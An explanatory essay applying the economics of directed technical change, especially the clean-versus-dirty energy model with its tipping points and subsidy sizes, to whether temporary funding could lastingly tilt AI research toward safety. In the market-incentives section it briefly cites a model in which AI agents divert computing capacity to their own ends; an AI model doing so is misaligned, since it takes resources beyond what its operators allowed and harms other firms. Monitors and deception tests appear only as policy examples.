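# Directed technical change as a model for steering AI research toward safety

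## What directed technical change is and why it is applied to AI safety

Directed technical change is the branch of economics that explains why researchers improve one technology rather than another. It treats technological progress as having a direction as well as a speed, whereas simpler theories of growth treat technology as a single quantity that rises faster or slower. A country has a limited number of scientists and engineers, so more work on petrol engines means less on batteries, and profit and policy determine which of the two improves.

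The best-known result from directed technical change is that, under certain conditions, a temporary subsidy can permanently move energy research from dirty to clean technologies, because after some years the clean ones are good enough to attract researchers without it. People who worry about AI would like a similar result in their field. The question is whether researchers would continue working on AI safety after governments, donors or AI companies had paid for a few years of extra work on it.

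### From Hicks to Acemoglu

The British economist John Hicks first argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, the price change spurs invention, particularly of ways to use less of that input. High wages, for example, lead to the invention of labour-saving machines. Economists call this induced innovation. Hicks said little about who pays for the research or what else the inventor could have worked on.

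Daron Acemoglu developed the theory of directed technical change, starting with a 1998 paper on why new technologies had favoured skilled workers. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) then gave the theory its general form. In this theory, inventors work for profit, and two forces affect that profit.

One force is the market-size effect, which pulls research toward the technology with more users. A pill for a common illness may cost a drug company the same in laboratory work as a pill for a rare one, but the first pill has far more buyers. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn later tested the effect in the drug industry in *Market Size in Innovation*.

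The other is the price effect, which pulls research toward the technology whose output is scarcer and more expensive. A device that saves a driver 100 litres of petrol a year is worth twice as much when the price of petrol doubles, so engineers have more reason to invent it. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports ample evidence that innovation responds to higher fuel and energy prices.

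The two effects usually oppose each other, because an abundant good has a large market but a low price. Their relative strength depends on the elasticity of substitution (ε), which measures how readily buyers replace one input with another as relative prices change. The inputs are substitutes when ε is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. In the standard formula, doubling one good's output relative to another's multiplies its relative price by 2^(−1/ε) and its relative revenue by 2^(1−1/ε). With ε at 3, the price falls by about a fifth but revenue rises by nearly 60 percent, so more research goes to the abundant good. With ε at 0.5, the price falls by three quarters and revenue halves, so more research goes to the scarce good.

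One consequence, which Acemoglu used to explain wages, is that a bigger supply of graduates can end up raising graduates' pay if ε is large enough. More graduates mean a bigger market for the tools they use, so inventors improve those tools, and this raises graduates' pay by more than the extra competition lowers it.

Past research also affects the direction of new research, because it makes further work in the same field more productive or more profitable. Economists call this path dependence. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, illustrates it with AI in mind, using a model in which a fixed pool of scientists works on two rival designs of a general-purpose technology over two rounds of research. If the designs start level, the scientists split evenly. Suppose instead that one design is a step ahead and that a step is worth 100. If both teams succeed in the next round,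 the leader's scientists share about 42 and the laggard's about 17. If only one team succeeds, it earns 50 if it is the leader and 25 if it is the laggard. The leading design earns more either way, so more scientists join it, even though they are free to switch.

### Safety research and capabilities research

Applying directed technical change to AI requires two technologies to choose between, here safety research and capabilities research. Safety research mainly reduces the harm AI systems cause at a given level of capability, while capabilities research mainly enables them to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research typically includes interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and methods for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. The two kinds of research compete for people and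 compute (chips, data centres and electricity). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats compute as one stock that a company divides among customers, capability research and safety research.

The definitions look clean enough, but researchers disagree about where the boundary runs, and for more than one reason.

Definitions of AI safety differ in which harms they count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They also find that many people in the field talk and act as though only catastrophes from future systems qualified. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses language models to classify research papers, deliberately adopts the narrower definition because it governs which risks trigger action in companies'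 safety frameworks, and puts discrimination and privacy under "AI ethics". Neither definition is a mistake, but the number of papers counted as safety research depends on which one is used.

A harder problem is that the same work can improve both safety and capabilities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list training on human preferences among the methods for preventing harm, but this training also makes a chatbot more helpful, and so easier to sell. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), call such side effects "capabilities externalities" and suggest that researchers judge a project by how much it improves safety relative to general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines the incentives in more detail, noting that work can be labeled safety research because a safety team released it or because a company wants to look responsible. It proposes that every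 new safety test be reported with a measure of how closely its scores correlate with general capability.

Some safety work instead reduces a model's capabilities. "Machine unlearning" suppresses what a model can do in a dangerous domain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that this makes models safer but sacrifices some good uses of the same knowledge.

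A subsidy for AI safety funds any work labeled as safety research. If much of that work also raises capabilities, the subsidy shifts research toward safety less than one would expect from its budget, and could even shift it toward capabilities.

### Two market failures

Economists have two standard reasons not to leave the choice to the market, unpriced harms and unpaid benefits, and both go back to Arthur Pigou. His example of a harm, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, was factory smoke, which the neighbours suffer but the factory's costs leave out. His example of a benefit was knowledge, which spills over to people who never paid for it.

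An AI company collects the revenue from a more capable model but bears only part of the loss if the model does damage. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the version of this that arises between rivals, where each company bears only part of the catastrophic risk that its own speed adds. The term covers only losses to the companies, which leave the public's losses out of their calculations entirely.

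The failure is only partial, though. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the model's provider invests in safety so it can charge them more. Competition among those businesses generally raises this investment. Profit therefore gives the provider a reason to prevent harms to paying customers, but no such reason to prevent harms that fall on strangers or on everyone at once.

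The other failure is that a team that invents a good interpretability method can seldom charge the rivals who copy it, let alone the people who build on it ten years later, so it does less of this work than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, applied both failures to AI in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture. Developers gain profit or strategic advantage from capability, while the benefits of defensive work go largely to rivals and future generations. Leigh concludes that markets produce a "distorted composition of innovation", with too little of the defensive kind.

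Leigh argues this from incentives, but gives too little support for the step from the knowledge failure to favouring safety in particular. Capabilities researchers also go unpaid for much of what others build on their work, so the knowledge failure alone is a reason to subsidise all research. It favours safety only if safety researchers capture a smaller share of the value they create than capabilities researchers do, or if their field is young enough that today's results matter mainly as a foundation for later ones. Both conditions seem plausible, but neither follows from the general theory.

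The two failures also call for different remedies. A tax on harm gives companies a reason to want safer technology, while a research subsidy pays inventors for what others learn from their work. Neither policy corrects both failures. In *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) argued that governments need a portfolio of policies to address pollution because the two failures interact.

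### A goal and a mechanism

People concerned with AI risk had come to the question of direction in a different way. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the idea as far back as the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making attack impractical.

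*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints and comments on a passage in which Bostrom argues that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential. He argues that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. Nielsen thinks this dismisses bans too quickly, since a lock on the front door is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. His main objection, though, is that nobody can reliably say which technologies to promote and which to delay. For example, a missile shield looks defensive but may tempt its owner to strike first. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote because it would help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would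 include it today.

Even with the lists settled, differential technological development is only a goal. A funder can use it to decide which inventions should come first, but not to predict what a grant will do. Suppose a grant draws ten researchers out of capabilities work. If their old jobs pay well, other people will take them, and the grant may change who does capabilities work without changing the direction of research.

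Directed technical change assumes that researchers work where the expected reward is higher. It explains how prices, market size, the current state of each technology, and policy affect that reward, and under what conditions a push toward one technology has lasting effects. It doesn't determine which technologies are dangerous, so a modeller has to specify that, as Gans does by attaching an uncertain harm to each of the two designs.

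### The questions, and what could answer them

A funder would first want to know how large a subsidy must be before researchers and companies prefer safety work to what they would otherwise do. The second question is about the tipping point, the ratio of the two technologies' quality beyond which researchers choose the formerly lagging one without a subsidy. The third is whether a tilt (a deliberate shift of effort from capabilities toward safety, by subsidy, tax, quota or pledge) would outlast the policy behind it. The answers are related, because if AI safety has no tipping point, support must be funded every year for as long as the danger lasts.

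Formal theory can show which assumptions produce a tipping point and which rule one out, but not which assumptions are true of AI. Calibrated simulations put numbers into the theory, and their results are only as reliable as those numbers. In Gan's baseline, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a common rule would stretch this to 69 months. The 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed are both inputs, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says that these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

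Econometric studies measure how much inventors actually redirected their work when a price or a market changed. This evidence is much firmer, but it comes from other industries, such as cars and medicines. Case histories can follow a shift in research for decades, including the years after support ended. However, many things changed at once, so it is hard to say what made the shift last. Observation of AI research studies the subject directly, but the record is short, and every count of safety work depends on where its disputed boundary is drawn.

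Economists developed most of the detailed theory of directed technical change to study energy, after earlier work on wages. *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* (Hemous and Olsen, 2021) reviews both literatures. Economists began applying the theory to AI only recently. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) used a model of directed technical change to study catastrophic risks in general, with AI as one example. Gans's paper followed in 2024.

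Results from energy research may not apply to AI safety. A solar panel and a coal plant both supply electricity, so either can replace the other. A method for making an AI model safer does not obviously replace anything, and it is disputed whether safety counts as a substitute for capability. The scarce resource may also differ. Models of energy research can reasonably assume a fixed pool of scientists, but AI companies also ration compute, and AI systems can do some of the research themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that such automation could speed up both safety and capability research, and that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. If so, a subsidy large enough to maintain the balance between them one year could be too small the next.

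## The clean and dirty technology model and its tipping point

The idea that a temporary subsidy could permanently redirect research comes mainly from a model in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012). The economy in the model can run on clean or dirty energy, and its scientists choose which to improve. The model is small enough that a reader can find the tipping point, and the subsidy needed to reach it, with a calculator.

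### Two inputs and one pool of scientists

Firms in the model combine a clean input, such as solar power, with a dirty input, such as coal power, to make everything that people consume. Total output Y is

Y = (Y_c^((ε−1)/ε) + Y_d^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1)),

where Y_c and Y_d are the amounts of the clean and dirty inputs and ε is the elasticity of substitution between them. The formula treats the inputs alike, so coal has no advantage over solar except what past research has given it. With ε above 1, firms could manage with only one of the two. With ε below 1 they need both, and a shortage of one holds back production however plentiful the other is.

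Workers and machines produce each input. Workers can move between the two sectors but machines can't, since a better coal turbine is of no use to a solar farm. A share α of each input's revenue goes to machines and the rest goes to workers. A_c and A_d are the average quality of clean and dirty machines, so a higher A_c means the same workforce produces more solar power.

Time runs in periods, which the paper's numerical example sets at five years. At the start of each period every scientist chooses a sector, and chance decides which machine in that sector the scientist works on. The work succeeds with probability η_c in the clean sector and η_d in the dirty one, and a success improves the machine by a fixed proportion γ. The successful scientist holds a patent for that one period, after which anyone can build on the better machine. If a share s_c of all scientists chooses clean research,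 then

A_c (this period) = (1 + γη_c s_c) × A_c (last period),

and the same rule applies to dirty machines. In the numerical example, quality grows by 2 percent a year, or 10 percent per period, in a sector where all the scientists work.

Two assumptions in this set-up matter later. First, each improvement is a percentage of existing quality, so scientists add more to a technology that is already good, and nothing they learn in one sector helps the other. Second, the number of scientists is fixed, so everyone who joins clean research leaves dirty research. Hémous, one of the model's four authors, acknowledges in a review with Dechezleprêtre that this second assumption isn't innocuous, because a policy that promotes clean innovation then automatically reduces dirty innovation and growth.

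Only the dirty input does damage. Each unit lowers environmental quality, which recovers at a limited rate and only up to a ceiling. If environmental quality reaches zero, it stays there, which the paper calls an environmental disaster. Dirty output that keeps growing will eventually do damage faster than the environment can recover, so avoiding disaster requires that it stop growing in time.

### The ratio of research profits

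Scientists choose clean research if the ratio of expected profits, Π_c/Π_d, is above 1.

A patent holder sells more machines when the sector's product commands a higher price, when more people work in the sector, and when the machines are better. The profit on a machine in the clean sector comes to α(1−α) × p_c^(1/(1−α)) × L_c × A_c, where p_c is the price of the clean input and L_c is the number of workers who produce it. The dirty sector has the same formula with its own price, workforce and quality. Multiply each profit by the chance of success, divide clean by dirty, and the constants drop out:

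Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d).

The ratio η_c/η_d compares how often the two kinds of research succeed. The price term captures the price effect, and L_c/L_d captures the market-size effect, since a sector with more workers buys more machines. The ratio of last period's qualities, A_c/A_d, captures what the paper calls the direct productivity effect, which is that a 10 percent improvement to a good machine is worth more than the same improvement to a poor one.

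These terms are not independent, because prices and employment themselves depend on how good the machines are. Better machines make their product cheaper, and since wages must be equal in the two sectors, the price ratio p_c/p_d works out at (A_c/A_d)^−(1−α). Raised to the power 1/(1−α), that becomes A_d/A_c, which is simply the productivity term upside down. So the price effect and the productivity effect cancel, and the market-size effect decides the matter. Employment follows L_c/L_d = (A_c/A_d)^(−φ), with φ = (1−α)(1−ε), and therefore

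Π_c/Π_d ≈ (η_c/η_d) × (A_c/A_d)^(−φ).

The cancellation is approximate, because prices depend on this period's machines while scientists build on last period's. The exact formula multiplies the right-hand side by ((1+γη_c s_c)/(1+γη_d s_d))^(−φ−1), a small correction that matters close to the tipping point.

The sign of φ determines whether research goes to the more advanced sector or the less advanced one. Suppose dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones, α is one third, as in the paper, and both kinds of research succeed equally often. If ε is 3, then φ is −4/3. The clean input costs 59 percent more than the dirty one, but the dirty sector employs two and a half times as many people, so clean research pays only about 40 percent as much as dirty research. Every scientist therefore works on dirty machines. These improve by 10 percent, and in the next period clean research pays only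 35 percent as much as dirty research.

Suppose instead that ε is 0.5, which makes φ equal to +1/3. The prices are the same as before, but firms can't do without the clean input, and producing it with poor machines takes more people. The clean sector employs 26 percent more workers than the dirty one, so clean research pays 26 percent more. Scientists therefore choose clean research, and the technology gap closes without any policy.

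If ε is above 1 and clean technology is far enough behind, then without policy all research is dirty in every period, dirty output grows without limit, and disaster follows. The disaster comes sooner because scientists respond to profit. If they chose sectors at random, dirty machines would improve at half the speed, but a temporary subsidy couldn't redirect the scientists to clean research.

### Three regimes

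A policy has to move scientists to clean research and also stop dirty production from growing. Stopping that growth requires a higher elasticity than redirecting the research does.

In the paper, the inputs are strong substitutes if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is one third. Once all the scientists have moved to clean technology, A_d stays constant while A_c grows, and dirty output eventually changes in proportion to A_c^(α+φ). With the same α and ε = 3, the exponent is −1, so dirty output halves each time clean machines double in quality. The model became famous for the result that, with strong substitutes, a temporary subsidy averts disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition to survive the transition.

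The inputs are weak substitutes if ε lies between 1 and 1.5. A temporary subsidy still redirects research permanently, because scientists work on the more advanced technology, which is now the clean one. Yet dirty output keeps growing. At ε = 1.25 the exponent is +1/6, so each 10 percent improvement in clean machines eventually raises dirty output by about 1.6 percent, even though nobody has improved a dirty machine for decades. Cheap clean power makes the economy richer, so it can afford more machines of every kind, and the dirty input's rising relative price encourages people to produce more of it. Only permanent intervention, such as a lasting tax, prevents the disaster.

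If the inputs are complements, with ε below 1, clean research starts without intervention. Scientists work on the lagging clean technology until it catches up, then split between the two. A temporary subsidy doesn't change that split in the long run. Output can't grow unless both inputs grow, so dirty production rises with output, and only an end to economic growth averts the disaster.

So a tilt toward clean research can last indefinitely and still fail at its purpose, as it does with weak substitutes. The share of scientists in clean research is a poor measure of success, because it is 100 percent with both weak and strong substitutes.

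Energy probably falls on the favourable side. Acemoglu and colleagues didn't estimate ε, but reasoned that it should be high because electricity does the same job whatever its source, at least once people can store and transport it efficiently. Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011), in a comment also titled *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, objected that the paper's elasticities were unrealistic. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous have since collected estimates between 2 and 3 for clean and dirty energy in general, and above 3 for electricity generation. These are all well above 1.5, though not close to the 10 that Acemoglu and colleagues used as their high case.

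Disaster is also easier to avoid if the dirty input uses up a resource such as oil. As the cheap deposits run out, the dirty input becomes more expensive and its market shrinks. With ε above 1, all research eventually moves to clean technology without a subsidy, though the environment has to last until then. If the resource has owners who set its price with future scarcity in mind, disaster becomes harder to avoid, and if the discount rate and ε are both low enough, the market alone cannot prevent it.

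### How large a subsidy, and for how long

The subsidy in the paper adds a percentage, q, to the profits of successful clean scientists, and so multiplies Π_c/Π_d by 1+q. It has to be large enough that every scientist prefers clean research. For ε of at least (2−α)/(1−α), which is 2.5 here, the condition is

1 + q > (1+γη_d)^(−φ−1) × (η_d/η_c) × (A_d/A_c)^(−φ).

With α = 1/3, ε = 3, equal success rates and 10 percent growth per period, a 2:1 gap gives 1.1^(1/3) × 2^(4/3) ≈ 1.032 × 2.520 ≈ 2.601, so the initial subsidy must be just above 160 percent.

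The subsidy can shrink over time. Clean machines improve by 10 percent in each period of the subsidy while dirty machines do not, so the required value of 1+q falls by about 12 percent per period.

| Five-year period | Clean quality relative to dirty, at the start | Subsidy required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 160% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 129% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 102% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 56% |
| 6 | 0.81 | 38% |
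| 7 | 0.89 | 21% |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7% |
| 9 | 1.07 | none |

The subsidy can end once A_c/A_d exceeds a tipping point of (1+γη_d)^((φ+1)/φ) × (η_c/η_d)^(1/φ). With these numbers, the tipping point is 1.1^(1/4), or 1.024, so clean machines have to become slightly better than dirty ones. This takes eight periods, or 40 years.

With a 10:1 gap, the initial subsidy rises to about 2,120 percent, and the support has to last 25 periods, or 125 years. The first 17 periods only narrow the gap to about 2:1. The duration grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a 10:1 gap takes about three times as long to close as a 2:1 gap, though it is five times as wide. But the initial subsidy rate grows faster than the gap itself.

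These percentages look absurd partly because a subsidy has no upper limit. The paper notes that a tax on the profits of dirty innovators would have the same effect, and a 62 percent tax changes relative profits as much as a 160 percent subsidy. For the 10:1 gap, the equivalent tax is above 95 percent, which is close to a ban on profiting from dirty research.

The tipping point is near equal quality only because the example makes both kinds of research equally productive. If clean scientists succeeded half as often, clean machines would have to become about 1.7 times as good as dirty ones before scientists chose to work on them without a subsidy. Starting from a 2:1 gap, the initial subsidy would be 420 percent, and support would have to last 26 periods instead of 8. That is slightly longer than a 10:1 gap requires with equal success rates.

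For a given gap in quality, a higher ε means a much larger subsidy, because buyers abandon the worse technology more completely. But market shares are easier to observe than quality, and when buyers switch readily, a small quality gap can explain a large difference in sales. At ε = 3, a 2:1 gap gives the dirty sector two and a half times the clean sector's revenue. At ε = 10, a gap of only 1.17:1 has the same effect, and three periods of support are enough to close it. This is why the paper's optimal subsidies are smaller and shorter in its high-elasticity case.

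### Stopping one period early

Suppose the government facing the 2:1 gap ends its subsidy after seven periods instead of eight. By then, clean machines are 97.4 percent as good as dirty ones. Without the subsidy, clean research pays 0.3 percent less than dirty research even for a scientist who expects all the others to stay in clean research, so they all switch to dirty research. Dirty machines start improving by 10 percent a period again, clean machines stop improving, and after another seven periods the gap is back at 2:1. The 35 years of subsidy nearly double the quality of clean machines but do not permanently redirect research.

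A government that noticed its mistake after one period could still recover, but it would have to pay for two more periods, starting at 21 percent, instead of the single period at 7 percent that it had tried to save.

The result of stopping early is less certain when the gap began at 10:1. After 24 of the 25 periods, clean machines are 98.5 percent as good as dirty ones, and the model has more than one equilibrium at any ratio between 0.976 and 1.024. With ε above 2.5, scientists who work on clean machines make clean research more profitable for the others, because they enlarge the clean market by more than they lower its prices. The tipping point is therefore a narrow band of ratios in which the outcome depends on scientists' expectations, since each does better by staying in clean research if the others are expected to stay and by leaving if they are expected to leave.

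The same ambiguity affects the size of the subsidy, as Wiskich (2019) pointed out in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. For the 2:1 gap, a subsidy of about 144 percent keeps scientists in clean research if they are all there already, but drawing the first one over while all the others work on dirty machines takes 160 percent. The original paper's formula gives the higher figure, although its simulations of the optimal policy use the lower one. Wiskich thinks the higher figure exaggerates what a government would need, and proposes an intermediate one for the case where scientists or their employers coordinate on whatever pays them best.

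At ε = 3, the choice hardly matters. At ε = 10, again with the dirty sector earning two and a half times as much as the clean one, the range is 56 to about 306 percent. A funder could then save a lot of money by persuading researchers that their colleagues were about to move too.

At these elasticities, a split between clean and dirty research does not last on its own. Wiskich shows that any scientist who changes sector, in either direction, earns more by doing so. A government could impose a split by quota, however. Under the growth rule, with half the scientists in each sector, both technologies improve by 5 percent a period and the 2:1 gap never closes. With three quarters in clean research, it takes 16 periods to pass the tipping point instead of 8. So when both kinds of research are equally productive, a tilt toward clean research makes no progress toward the tipping point, however long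 it lasts, unless it moves more than half of all researchers.

### The cost of delay

In the model, the economic loss from the subsidy is slower growth while scientists work on the technology that contributes less to output. Funding the subsidy adds no further loss, because the government raises the money through a tax that doesn't distort economic decisions.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure this cost by the number of periods the economy needs after the switch to reach the output it would have reached in one period of dirty research. With the figures used above, the formula gives three periods for a 2:1 gap and eleven for a 10:1 gap. Each period is five years, so with the 10:1 gap the economy takes 55 years to grow as much as it could have in five.

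Each period without a policy widens the gap, because dirty machines improve by 10 percent and clean ones do not. It also adds one period to the support that clean research will eventually need. A government that faces a 2:1 gap and waits 20 years has to start with a subsidy of about 330 percent instead of 160 and continue it for 12 periods instead of 8. It passes the tipping point after 80 years, including the wait, instead of 40. The extra dirty output in the meantime also damages the environment, perhaps enough that the temporary subsidy no longer averts the disaster.

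Delay does more harm when the inputs are closer substitutes. Firms then rely almost entirely on whichever technology is better, so scientists' improvements to dirty machines during the delay are worth little after the switch. In the model, temporary policy is therefore most promising in the same cases where waiting is most harmful.

### A tax and a subsidy

A tax on the dirty input also redirects research because it shrinks the market for dirty machines. A tax at rate τ multiplies the profit ratio by (1+τ)^ε, in addition to the factor of 1+q from the subsidy. For the 2:1 gap at ε = 3, a tax of about 38 percent would move every scientist to clean research without any subsidy. A tax of 10 percent would reduce the required subsidy from 160 percent to 95 percent.

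Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best policy uses both the tax and the subsidy. The tax should equal the damage that another unit of dirty output does, now and later. Without the subsidy, the tax also has to move the scientists, and the government may have to set it far above that level, which makes production needlessly expensive while clean machines are still poor. In one of the paper's simulations, the initial tax has to be 40 times higher without the subsidy. Relying on the tax alone costs between 1 and 2 percent of consumption in these simulations, once one corrects a figure that Wiskich traces to an apparent programming error.

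The two instruments also need not end together. If people care enough about the future, the optimal subsidy is temporary whenever ε is above 1. The optimal tax is temporary only with strong substitutes, and even then it can last for a very long time. (The full optimal policy includes a third instrument, a subsidy for buying machines of either kind, because patent holders charge monopoly prices.)

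It's less clear why a correct tax wouldn't also be enough to direct research correctly. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous's explanation is that the benefits of clean research arrive later. During a transition, a better gas turbine is mostly useful in the next few years, while gas is still in use, whereas a better solar panel is mostly useful later, when solar power has a large market and other people have built on the design. Inventors collect the early returns but miss most of the late ones, so the market undervalues both kinds of research, and clean research more. At least for energy, this gives a reason why the knowledge failure should favour dirty technology over clean.

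The argument for a research subsidy is strongest if patents are short, and in the model they last only five years. *A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Greaker and Heggedal, 2012) replaces them with patents that last until somebody invents a better machine. Scientists then consider future taxes, and a moderate tax that they expect to rise can make clean research the better choice today. At ε = 10, this makes the subsidy unnecessary. At ε = 3, where clean technology starts further behind, the government still needs a temporary subsidy, partly because patents in a crowded field soon become obsolete, while a patent in the abandoned dirty sector faces no competition.

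Greaker and Heggedal concluded that the tax deserved more of the credit. They later moved closer to the original view. With Knut Einar Rosendahl, they built a model that has both forward-looking scientists and decreasing returns to research. In *Environmental Policy and the Direction of Technical Change* (2018), they concluded that governments should prioritise clean research because the gap between private and social value is greatest for clean research.

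Hart (2019), in *To Everything There Is a Season*, also found a role for both instruments, but a much larger one for the tax. In that model, which resembles standard climate-economy models more closely, the research subsidy starts high and then declines, while the tax on emissions rises without limit. A regulator achieves 91 percent of the possible benefits with the tax alone and 36 percent with the subsidy alone.

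The case for using both instruments still holds after changes to the patent rules and the model, but their relative importance shifts. This shift matters for AI because a charity or research council can pay for safety research but can't tax the harm that AI does. If Hart's model is the better guide, research funding is the weaker instrument, and it is the only one of the two that such funders have.

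## What part safety research plays in the model

The clean-energy model has a tipping point because solar and coal power are substitutes. Safety research may not be a substitute for capabilities research. Some of it produces AI systems that could replace riskier ones. Much of it makes the risky system itself less harmful, or provides something customers require before they buy, or benefits everyone at once, so that nobody can charge for it. Whether a temporary shift toward safety research would last depends on which of these descriptions is right.

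### Replacement

A drug company that needs the shape of a protein can use AlphaFold, an AI system that does little besides predict protein structures, or a general-purpose AI agent that browses the web and writes its own code. AlphaFold can do harm in far fewer ways. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, generality and skill within a domain, and proposes research on designs that avoid one of the three.

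Research on such designs is AI's closest equivalent to solar panel research, and a temporary subsidy could redirect developers permanently in the same way.

The model's weak point is the elasticity of substitution between safer and riskier systems. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to be low when a clean technology simply delivers less, such as less effective transport, and a system that is safe because it can do less has the same problem. The elasticity probably varies by task. A narrow tool for predicting protein structures may lack nothing the customer wants, but customers who need an agent to run an office want exactly the autonomy and generality that make it risky. A temporary subsidy might therefore permanently move protein prediction, but not office work, to safer systems.

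### Abatement

Filters and monitors for AI systems are abatement technologies, like a scrubber on a chimney. A filter that blocks requests for weapon recipes makes each conversation with a chatbot less dangerous, but it doesn't replace the chatbot and is useless without it. The same is true of a monitor that stops an AI agent's suspicious actions.

Acemoglu and colleagues sketch a variant of their model for this case. It has one kind of machine with two properties, productivity A and dirtiness e, and scientists can either raise A or lower e. If x is the number of machines in use, output is A^(1−α)x^α and damage is proportional to e^(1−α)x^α. Subsidies can still redirect research and prevent a disaster, but they have to be permanent and they reduce long-run growth.

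The support has to be permanent because the damage falls on other people, so a buyer gains nothing from a lower e. However clean the machines already are, an inventor who makes them cleaner has no customers once the support ends, so there is no tipping point after which it can stop. Buyers also use more machines as the machines improve. Without a tax, x rises in proportion to A, so damage follows A^α × e^(1−α) and starts growing again as soon as e stops falling.

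The variant also gives an idea of how much safety research would slow growth. With α at one third, e must fall by about 29 percent each time A doubles to keep damage constant. If scientists can lower e as fast as they can raise A, this takes about a third of all scientists indefinitely, and growth also falls by a third, from 2 percent a year to about 1.3.

A tax on harm, or legal liability for it, gives buyers a reason to want a lower e, so inventors who can lower e have customers while the tax is in force. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy also includes a research subsidy if patents expire or inventors build on one another's work.

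All this assumes that harm keeps growing with capability unless someone keeps working to reduce it. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats that as an open question in *safety tax functions*. The safety tax is the spending on safety needed to keep a dangerous technology safe at a given level of capability, as a percentage of spending on capabilities. In the example above it is 50 percent, because twice as many scientists work on A as on e. Some safety problems are "once-and-done". For example, fire-resistant materials also work in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind, so the tax falls to almost nothing after the discovery. Other problems are "ongoing", such as computer security, where each advance in the infrastructure creates new ways to attack it.

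Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for a typical technology to peak and then continue at a lower level. A temporary subsidy could pay for the peak, and it wouldn't matter that the researchers then left, because most of their work would be finished. Somebody would still have to bear the remaining tax for as long as the technology was in use.

### Complements

A bank has no use for an AI agent that invents account balances, however capable the agent is otherwise. For this customer, reliability and capability are complements, and AI companies move people to work on reliability whenever a lack of it limits sales.

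A temporary subsidy can't change the long-run split of researchers, which depends on how productive clean research (η_c) and dirty research (η_d) are. The clean field's share settles at η_d/(η_c+η_d), which is half if the two are equally productive and two thirds if clean research is half as productive as dirty research.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* develops this idea for businesses that build products on an AI model. The amount of safety training data each business wants is proportional to (market size × cost of accidents ÷ price of data)^(1/(1+β)), where β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data accumulate. If β is 1, doubling the market size raises this amount by 41 percent without any policy. A subsidy that halves the price of data has the same effect, but the formula depends only on the current price, so there is no reason for the increase to last after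 the subsidy ends.

In the same model, a subsidy to the AI provider can fail to make the product safer even while it is being paid. If the businesses do some safety training of their own, they cut it by an amount equivalent to any safety work the provider adds, so the subsidy only changes who pays. It makes the product safer only where the provider already does so much safety work that the businesses do none.

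Customers will pay to avoid failures they notice, and this model deliberately leaves out catastrophes. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), AI agents divert computing capacity to their own ends, and investors in AI capacity may not fully account for any harm this does to other firms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites studies of other industries that found firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety, though fear of losing users' trust works against this. At the time, no studies had directly examined safety investment in the AI market.

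The energy model leads to disaster when clean and dirty energy are complements, but that result probably doesn't carry over to AI. Solar power doesn't reduce the damage from the coal that firms must burn alongside it, whereas a method that makes an AI agent reliable for a bank may well protect people outside the bank too. How much it protects them is then a by-product of what the bank wanted.

### Public goods

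Acemoglu and colleagues also consider geoengineering research, which would reduce the damage from each unit of pollution or speed up the environment's recovery. No private firm in the model does this research, because the resulting innovations are pure public goods. An AI equivalent of research that reduces damage would be a general theory of how to control systems more capable than people, or a test for deception that any government could run. Vaccines and hardened software resemble the research that speeds up recovery, because they help society recover from an attack whichever company's model made it possible.

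A percentage subsidy on profits has no effect here because the research earns no profit. A funder has to pay the entire cost through grants or salaries, and the work stops when the funding ends. A tax on harm also encourages this research less than it encourages abatement, because each company would rather wait for a rival to do research that everyone can use.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied and that public grants remain essential, but that compulsory insurance might also help. If the insurer were a mutual owned by the AI companies, the requirement would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research, and they would share the cost for as long as the requirement stayed in place.

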